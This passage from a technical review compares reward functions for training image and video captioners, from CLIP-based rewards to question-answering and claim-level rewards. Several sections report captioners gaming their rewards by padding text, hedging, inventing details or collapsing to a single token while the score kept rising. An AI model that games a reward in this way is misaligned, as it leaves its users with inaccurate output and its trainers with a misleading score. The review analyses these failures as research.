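| RN50 | PAC-S | 32.2 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 44.3 |
| RN50 | Self-Cap | 72.0 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 37.7 |
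| ViT-B/32 | PAC-S | 40.7 | 22.4 | 5.1 | 50.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Self-Cap | 81.4 | 22.9 | 2.6 | 47.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | PAC-S | 51.1 | 24.6 | 4.6 | 46.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | Self-Cap | 82.7 | 24.7 | 2.2 | 44.7 |

With every encoder, Self-Cap cut repetition by about half and raised CIDEr by more than 30 points. SPICE hardly changed, so the repair improved the wording more than the content. Self-Cap also lowered R@1 by 2 to 7 points. DiCO, which needs no repaired CLIP, scored slightly higher than Self-Cap on CIDEr with ViT-B/32 (84.8) and clearly higher on R@1 (52.9).

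Part of the improvement came from shorter captions. In the six pairs that Moratelli and colleagues print, the PAC-S captions have 20 to 28 words and the Self-Cap captions have 13 to 15. For a photograph of Big Ben, the PAC-S caption mentions night three times and includes the passing cars, while the Self-Cap caption mentions night once and leaves out the cars.

The captions still contained 2.2 to 2.7 repeated words each, compared with about 1.5 after imitation. The new captioner may have learned to make errors that the fixed set of negatives did not cover. Collecting its captions and repairing CLIP a second time would test this, but Moratelli and colleagues report only one round.

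#### Results on other datasets

Moratelli and colleagues also tested the COCO-trained captioners on nocaps, VizWiz and Conceptual Captions. Self-Cap had a higher CIDEr than the PAC-S reward in all nine combinations of dataset and encoder. With ViT-B/32, for example, CIDEr on nocaps was 46.3 for Self-Cap and 35.7 for the PAC-S reward, compared with 27.0 and 20.1 on VizWiz and 19.4 and 9.8 on Conceptual Captions.

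On VizWiz, however, SPICE fell with all three encoders, from 12.2 to 10.2 with ViT-L/14. Self-Cap's captions were phrased more like the references but covered less of what the references mention. This matters because VizWiz's blind photographers depend on a caption's content more than most readers do.

### Self-made and hand-made negatives

The main evidence that a captioner's own errors make better negatives is an experiment in which Moratelli and colleagues repaired CLIP with different sets of negatives. They based the hand-made negatives on three faults they had seen in collapsed captioners: captions that end too early, a repeated last word, and a repeated idea, as in "a cat in the garden and a cat in the garden". To imitate these faults, they repeated or removed random words, swapped two words, or replaced one word with another from COCO's vocabulary. These edits resemble the five corruptions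 of 2022, without the insertions and the complete shuffle.

All the captioners in the table use ViT-B/32.

| Negatives used to repair CLIP | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 41.2 | 27.4 | 22.3 | 0.812 |
| From the CLIP-S captioner | 57.3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 0.808 |
| From the PAC-S captioner | 78.9 | 27.4 | 21.9 | 0.803 |
| Hand-made + PAC-S captioner | 70.0 | 27.1 | 21.8 | 0.798 |
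| Hand-made + both captioners | 60.4 | 27.3 | 21.7 | 0.802 |
| Both captioners | 81.4 | 27.3 | 21.9 | 0.800 |

(The main results give a SPICE of 22.9 for the last version, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

Negatives taken from the captioner's own output nearly doubled CIDEr, and adding hand-made negatives to them lowered it by 21 points. Adding hand-made negatives to both sets of self-made ones left METEOR unchanged and lowered SPICE by only 0.2, and hand-made negatives alone tied for the best SPICE score. Moratelli and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that hand-made negatives are ineffective and make all the reference-based scores worse. The large differences are in CIDEr, which is sensitive to phrasing and length.

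#### Did the hand-made negatives do anything?

The reward trained with these negatives gave this captioner a CIDEr of 41.2, compared with 1.1 for plain CLIP-S and 40.7 for PAC-S, which used none of the negatives. The 41.2 and 40.7 both come from a CLIP trained further on cleaner captions, and that training could account for the whole gain over CLIP-S. A run that trained CLIP on COCO's images and references without any negatives would have settled this, but Moratelli and colleagues don't report one.

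Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that CLIP can learn from negatives made by a rule, in their case swapping words. The more likely problem is that such training teaches CLIP to recognise the rule's traces, as Hsieh and colleagues found, while the captioner makes different mistakes. Even a program designed around observed faults may not reproduce them. For instance, repeating random words will seldom produce "a cat in the garden and a cat in the garden".

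Shorter captions, rather than better grammar, might also explain some of the 40-point difference. Collapsed captions tend to be long, so a CLIP model trained with them as negatives could learn to score long captions lower. Hand-made negatives are close in length to the references and would not have this effect. Moratelli and colleagues report neither caption lengths nor repetition counts for these runs.

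#### Why might adding hand-made negatives hurt?

The contrastive loss pushes each negative away from the image in proportion to the exponential of its scaled similarity, so the negatives that fit the image best are pushed hardest. Suppose a reference caption has a cosine similarity of 0.300 with the image, a copy with one word removed has 0.298, and a collapsed caption that training has already pushed down has 0.270. With a scaling factor of 100, the loss pushes the damaged copy about 16 times (e^2.8) as hard as the collapsed caption. Hand-made negatives like the damaged copy could therefore dominate training.

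Some of these negatives are still good captions, as when the program removes only the word "small" from a description of a small black dog. Occasional mistakes like this do little harm in a separate classifier, but in the similarity score they would make training push a true caption strongly away from its own image, because the two match so well.

This mechanism is plausible, but the results only partly support it. If it had made CLIP worse at judging content, SPICE should have fallen more than it did. It is also hard to explain why adding the CLIP-S captioner's errors to the PAC-S captioner's raised CIDEr from 78.9 to 81.4, while adding the same errors to a mixture that already contained hand-made negatives lowered it from 70.0 to 60.4. If self-made negatives were simply better, adding more of them should not have lowered CIDEr. Chance differences between runs may be part of the reason,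 but the results include no repeated runs that would show how large these differences are.

### The kind of negative and the place where it is used

These results do not show that the 2022 method fails, because Moratelli and colleagues put hand-made negatives into the similarity score, while *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* used them to train a separate output whose score is added to CLIP-S. With RN50, the 2022 captioner had a CIDEr of about 71, close to Self-Cap's 72.0, and repeated fewer words per caption (1.5 against 2.7). Self-Cap scored higher on SPICE (21.8 against 19.6) and slightly higher on R@1 (37.7 against 35.3).

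The 2022 captioner also did well on unfamiliar images. Its CIDEr was 54.0 on nocaps, 20.4 on VizWiz and 18.0 on Conceptual Captions, compared with 30.4, 19.7 and 15.9 for Self-Cap with RN50. These figures come from two papers by the same group, which may not have used exactly the same test images, so the large gap on nocaps calls for some caution.

Each combination of negative and place has now produced at least one CIDEr score on COCO:

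| Negatives | In a separate classifier | In the similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 71.0 (Cho and colleagues, RN50); 41.2 (Chaffin and colleagues, OFA) | 41.2 (Moratelli and colleagues, ViT-B/32) |
| The captioner's own | 46.2 (Chaffin and colleagues, OFA) | 72.0 (Moratelli and colleagues, RN50); 81.4 (the same, ViT-B/32) |

The two scores of 41.2 are a coincidence. The same 2022 classifier was part of one captioner that scored 71.0 and another that scored 41.2, so the choice of captioner and training settings can matter as much as the negatives. Only comparisons within a single study are reliable. In Chaffin and colleagues' study, switching to the captioner's own errors as negatives for a separate classifier raised CIDEr by 5 points, even with continual updates. In Moratelli and colleagues' study, the same switch for the similarity score raised CIDEr by 40 points. Negatives from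 the captioner's own output may therefore matter most when the similarity score also has to judge grammar.

Separating the effect of the kind of negative from the effect of where it is used would take four runs with the same captioner, image encoder and training schedule. Researchers would prepare one set of hand-made negatives and one of collapsed captions, matched in number and length. They would use each set once to train a separate classifier, leaving CLIP-S unchanged, and once to repair CLIP. If hand-made negatives did badly in both uses, the cause would be the kind of negative. If they did badly only in the similarity score, the cause would be where Moratelli and colleagues used them.

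A fifth run, with CLIP trained on the references alone, would show what the negatives add to ordinary further training. A sixth could refresh the collapsed captions during training to measure how much updating them helps. Each run would need to be repeated several times, and the captions compared at similar R@1, because CIDEr alone can't distinguish better grammar from shorter captions in COCO's style.

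## Fluency and length in large vision-language captioners, 2025 to 2026

The 2022 grammar term was designed for small captioners that wrote one sentence of about ten words. Captioners now usually start as large vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, and they write whole paragraphs. Broken grammar is no longer their main failure. When trained on a reward, they tend to exploit it by padding their captions, leaving out details that might be wrong, or describing things that aren't in the picture, usually in good English. Researchers have largely stopped using learned grammar classifiers in these rewards.

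### Comparing captions in groups

Most of these captioners train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The captioner writes several captions for an image, often eight, and each caption gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes captions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

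As in self-critical training, only differences in reward between captions affect the model's update. A large model will usually write eight well-formed captions, so a grammar classifier would give them nearly equal scores, and subtracting the mean would remove most of the classifier's influence.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose eight captions differ only in their grammar scores, with four at 0.98 and four at 0.99. Their advantages are −1 and +1, just as if the scores had been 0 and 1. Training would then favour whatever feature of the wording caused the difference of 0.01.

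### Captions that have to answer questions

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, judged a caption by how useful it is for answering questions about the image. A small text-only language model answers N sampled multiple-choice questions from the caption alone, and the reward is the share it answers correctly. A vision-language model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that a smaller vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, which left about 75,000 images.

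They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained it on scores from two judge models that rated captions directly. The table shows how often a text-only model could answer questions from the resulting captions, averaged over 11 benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy | Effect on the captions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.9% | |
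| UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4% | Shrank until only ":description" was left |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5% | Grew into long passages unrelated to the image |
| Question answering | 48.3% | Became more detailed |

With the question-answering reward, the small captioner scored 48.3%, the same as a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family. Xing and colleagues attribute the other two results to the judges' biases. UnifiedReward was trained on the short captions used with image generators, and the other judge gave higher scores to long-winded text.

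The collapse to ":description" shows that a large captioner can still stop producing coherent language entirely. The judge-trained captioners presumably had the same KL penalty as CapRL, so the penalty did not prevent the collapse.

The benchmark test closely resembles the reward, so it is not an independent check. Xing and colleagues ran a better check by training new vision-language models on the captions. With the same images, models trained on the new captions averaged 58.7 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for models trained on captions from an existing dataset.

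Neither test measures grammar. The reward doesn't require sentences, since a reader can answer a question about the frisbee's colour from "frisbee red" as well as from a sentence. But it depends more on word order than CLIP-S does, because a text-only reader needs word order to tell whether the man is chasing the dog or the dog is chasing the man.

### A reward for stopping in time

A captioner trained to answer unknown questions has a reason to keep writing, because any extra detail might answer one of them. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video and saw captions grow longer as training progressed. More than 30% of them reached the length limit and broke off. Their remedy was a reward for length:

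R = R_acc + α · R_format + β · R_len

R_acc is the share of correct answers. R_len is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and 0 for those above 3,072. For a caption of n tokens in between, it is

R_len = (3,072 − n) / 1,024

By default, the text-only model answers eight sampled questions per caption, so one more correct answer adds 0.125 to the reward. If β were 1, that would offset the loss from 128 extra tokens in the range where the length reward falls. Below 2,048 tokens, extra length does not lower the reward, so a captioner could still use 1,500 tokens for what it could have written in 500.

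With the length reward, caption length stabilised. The captioner performed about as well on several video benchmarks with shorter captions, so much of the extra text was redundant. Caption generation during training was also about 9% faster. A length limit can deal with sentences that break off, which a grammar classifier might otherwise have to penalise.

R_format applies only to videos, where captions include timestamps. Half of it is the share of timestamps that are valid, and the other half depends on whether they are in chronological order. It is a fluency term in a narrow sense, since it gives the full reward to well-formed timestamps even if the events described never happened.

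### Fluent captions with more mistakes

The length reward did not keep the captions accurate. Yang and colleagues compared their video captioner with its base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on recall (the share of the reference content that a caption covers) and precision (the share of the caption that a judge model accepts as correct).

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
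|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The share of content that the judge rejected on the object test rose from about 20% to 29%. Some of the rejected content may have been correct, because a detailed caption can include true details that the references omit. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that longer captions occasionally included invented details.

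*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem more directly in its training curves for images. Late in training on a question-answering reward, captions became markedly less correct while the reward kept rising. This is over-optimisation by the usual definition, though a judge model, not people, measured correctness. It happened because the questions cover only part of the image. If a caption answers eight out of ten questions and adds five invented details that no question mentions, its reward stays at 0.8.

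Tang and colleagues therefore added a correctness reward. A model splits the caption into short statements, and a judge checks each one against the image:

R = α · completeness + (1 − α) · correctness

The reward measures completeness as the share of questions that the caption answers. Training Qwen3-VL-2B on this reward, using 44,000 images with about ten questions each, raised its average score from 41.4 to 46.4 in comparisons with captions from three other models. A score of 100 means winning every comparison. The judge was a larger model from the same family, so it may share some of the captioner's biases.

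### Counting claims instead of words

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, also check captions claim by claim. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who studied reward model overoptimization.) Their reward, CuRe, compares each caption with a reference description that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote for the same video. Suppose a caption makes C claims. The video supports S of them, and M of those also match one of the C* claims in the reference. Leaving aside the ten categories into which CuRe sorts the claims, the scores are

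precision = [ M + 0.5 · (S − M) ] / C

recall = (M + 0.5x) / (C* + 0.5x), where x is the smaller of S − M and C* − M

R = 0.7 · precision + 0.3 · recall − Ω

A true claim missing from the reference gets half credit, and x limits how much such claims can add to recall. Without this limit, the captioner padded its output with true but redundant details.

Even with half credit, extra details can lower the reward. Suppose the reference has 30 claims and a caption makes 20, all of which match, for a reward of 0.90. Adding ten true details that the reference lacks would reduce the reward to 0.80, while adding ten invented ones would reduce it to 0.67. The reward discourages invention more than padding, but it also discourages some details a reader might want.

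Ω is the penalty for excessive length:

Ω = 0.2 · min( 1, max(0, C/C* − 1.5) )

If the reference has 30 claims, a caption can make up to 45 without a penalty. The penalty is 0.1 at 60 claims and 0.2 at 75 or more. This cap keeps one enormous caption from dominating training. The penalty depends on the number of claims, so empty phrases don't increase it unless the model that splits up the caption treats them as claims.

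Gao, Dong and colleagues also apply a KL penalty, with a small weight of 0.005, in the training loss and not in the reward. They tested several rewards with a captioner first trained on Gemini's captions, using the F1 score on DREAM-1K, which combines precision and recall.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
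| Simple claim precision and recall | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Full CuRe reward | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

Judging claims separately improved precision far more than judging the whole caption did, with slightly lower recall. The length penalty's contribution is unclear. It is listed only for the full reward, so it could explain part of the final gain, and none of these runs removes only the length penalty or only the KL penalty.

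### Invention against omission

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward that makes the balance between inventing and omitting details adjustable. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the captioner's text and a reference caption and checks each against the image. It then assigns errors to either side, with a weight of 1 for style, 1.25 for omissions and 1.6 for false claims. With D differences and total error weights E for the captioner and E_ref for the reference, one version of the reward is

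R = ½ − ½ · (E − E_ref) / (1.6 · D)

Suppose there are ten differences. The captioner makes two false claims and two omissions, for a total of 5.7, while the reference makes one false claim and four omissions, for a total of 6.6. The captioner receives 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 for a tie.

Changing the weights trades one kind of error for the other. The table gives the average number of each per caption on 160 images with human-written references.

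| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Invented details | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first and last rows, the captioner made 0.86 fewer inventions and 0.43 more omissions, or about two fewer inventions for each additional omission. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. Someone searching a photo collection may prefer coverage, while a blind reader who can't check the picture may prefer accuracy.

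A single score from 0 to 10 for the whole caption hides this choice. When the same judge gave such scores, the reward rose quickly and captions became much shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more omissions. This was partly because the judge was instructed to penalise hallucination more than omission. The instructions also included coverage, clarity and no unnecessary repetition, but the captions still shrank. The average score on a benchmark of detailed description was 69.5 before reward training, 65.8 after training with whole-caption scores and no reference, and 71.5 after training with the reward based on differences.

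Gemini wrote the references, supplied the reward and counted the errors in the evaluation, so these results are not fully independent. Three human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. The rank correlation between Gemini's error counts and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 0.54 for invented facts but only 0.33 for missing facts, so the figures for missing facts are less certain.

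#### Hedging

A captioner can also avoid errors by being vague. "Possibly a red or orange car" is grammatical and hard to mark as false. *ClaimDiff-RL* counters this by telling the judge to treat hedging as an error when the image is clear, and by multiplying the reward by

exp( −0.1 × excess hedges )

The penalty starts when a caption contains more than one hedge per 90 words. A 200-word caption with seven hedges has five too many and keeps 61% of its reward. The method's description also lists repetition as an error, but the printed instructions to the judge contain no rule against it.

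These safeguards did not remove over-optimisation altogether. All the captioners in the comparison come from step 200 of training, because performance declined after that.

### Object lists and the KL penalty

Ungrammatical captions remain a concern when a reward only counts objects. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, tried to stop InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, from mentioning objects that aren't in the image. This happens mostly in long captions. When they asked for detailed captions of COCO images, about 60% contained an invented object, compared with 3% to 7% when they asked for short ones.

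CHAIR, the usual measure of this fault, is the share of the objects mentioned that are not in the image. Nguyen and colleagues first used 1 − CHAIR as the reward, and the captioner learned to mention fewer objects. Precision rose from 72.9% to 93.7%, but recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions, fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. They then combined precision P and recall R in an Object Consistency Score:

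OCS = 2PR / (P + R)

With this reward, the captioner had 93.2% precision and 70.2% recall. Its captions included far fewer nonexistent objects than before and almost as many real ones.

OCS does not depend on grammar. For a photograph of a person, skis and a backpack, the list "person skis backpack" would score 1, while a grammatical sentence that mentions only the person and the skis would score 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a captioner trained with this reward may produce incoherent or ungrammatical text, such as a list of objects. CLIP-S had a similar weakness.

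They offer two remedies. When reference captions are available, they add METEOR and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a language model:

R = OCS + 0.1 · METEOR + 1 · BERTScore

Without references, training relies on a KL penalty. The penalty also provides more frequent feedback than OCS, because it applies at every token while OCS comes only at the end of a caption. Training adjusts the penalty's weight to keep the divergence from the original model close to 0.05.

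| Reward | Captions with an invented object | SPICE | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.1% | 10.9 | 1.1 | 85.8 |
| OCS and KL penalty | 17.8% | 11.0 | 1.5 | 86.9 |

The share of captions with an invented object fell by 41 percentage points (the headline "41%" reduction), or 70% relative to the starting model. Average length fell from 110 to 81 tokens. Adding METEOR and BERTScore raised SPICE to 14.6 and BLEU to 6.6, but barely changed the share of mentioned objects that were invented, which was 6.9% with them and 6.8% without.

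The captions printed in the paper are ordinary paragraphs, not lists, but there is no proof that the KL penalty was responsible, because the ablation study varies the object score and the reference-based measures but not the penalty. The original model was also frozen, and training changed only 20 learned vectors placed before the instruction and a small network that estimates future reward. As with ESPER's frozen GPT-2, limiting training in this way may have been enough to limit how far the language could drift. The danger of object lists is therefore plausible but untested, and the results come from single training runs.

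The penalty also left other mistakes in place. One caption from the trained model describes some zebras as "standing on top of each other". The sentence is grammatical and the image does contain zebras, so neither a grammar classifier nor OCS would penalise it much.

### Why grammar classifiers fell out of use

CapRL, CapRL++, CCCaption, CuRe, *ClaimDiff-RL* and Nguyen and colleagues' captioner do not use a learned grammar classifier. None of these studies tested one and found it useless, so the reasons for leaving it out have to be inferred from how the systems work.

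The most likely reason is that their captioners are fluent from the start, so a grammar score would barely distinguish between captions in the same group. Standard GRPO also already includes a KL penalty as a safeguard. In addition, the common faults today occur in grammatically correct captions. A classifier trained on shuffled and deleted words is unlikely to penalise a redundant paragraph, a hedge or a mention of a snowboarder who isn't in the image.

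The 2022 classifier would also be hard to reuse. Its input comes from CLIP's text encoder, which accepts at most 77 tokens. The average caption from Nguyen and colleagues' captioner is longer than that, and captions in *ClaimDiff-RL* typically run to 150 to 300 words. Researchers would therefore need to train a new classifier on damaged paragraphs.

Explicit fluency terms survive mainly as simple rules, such as the timestamp check in CapRL++. The best-known example comes from outside captioning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, partly on rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. An earlier version had mixed several languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

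r = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek's reward is the fraction of words in the target language, so a text with 170 English words out of 200 scores 0.85 when the target is English. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. The reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so 200 shuffled English words would score 1.
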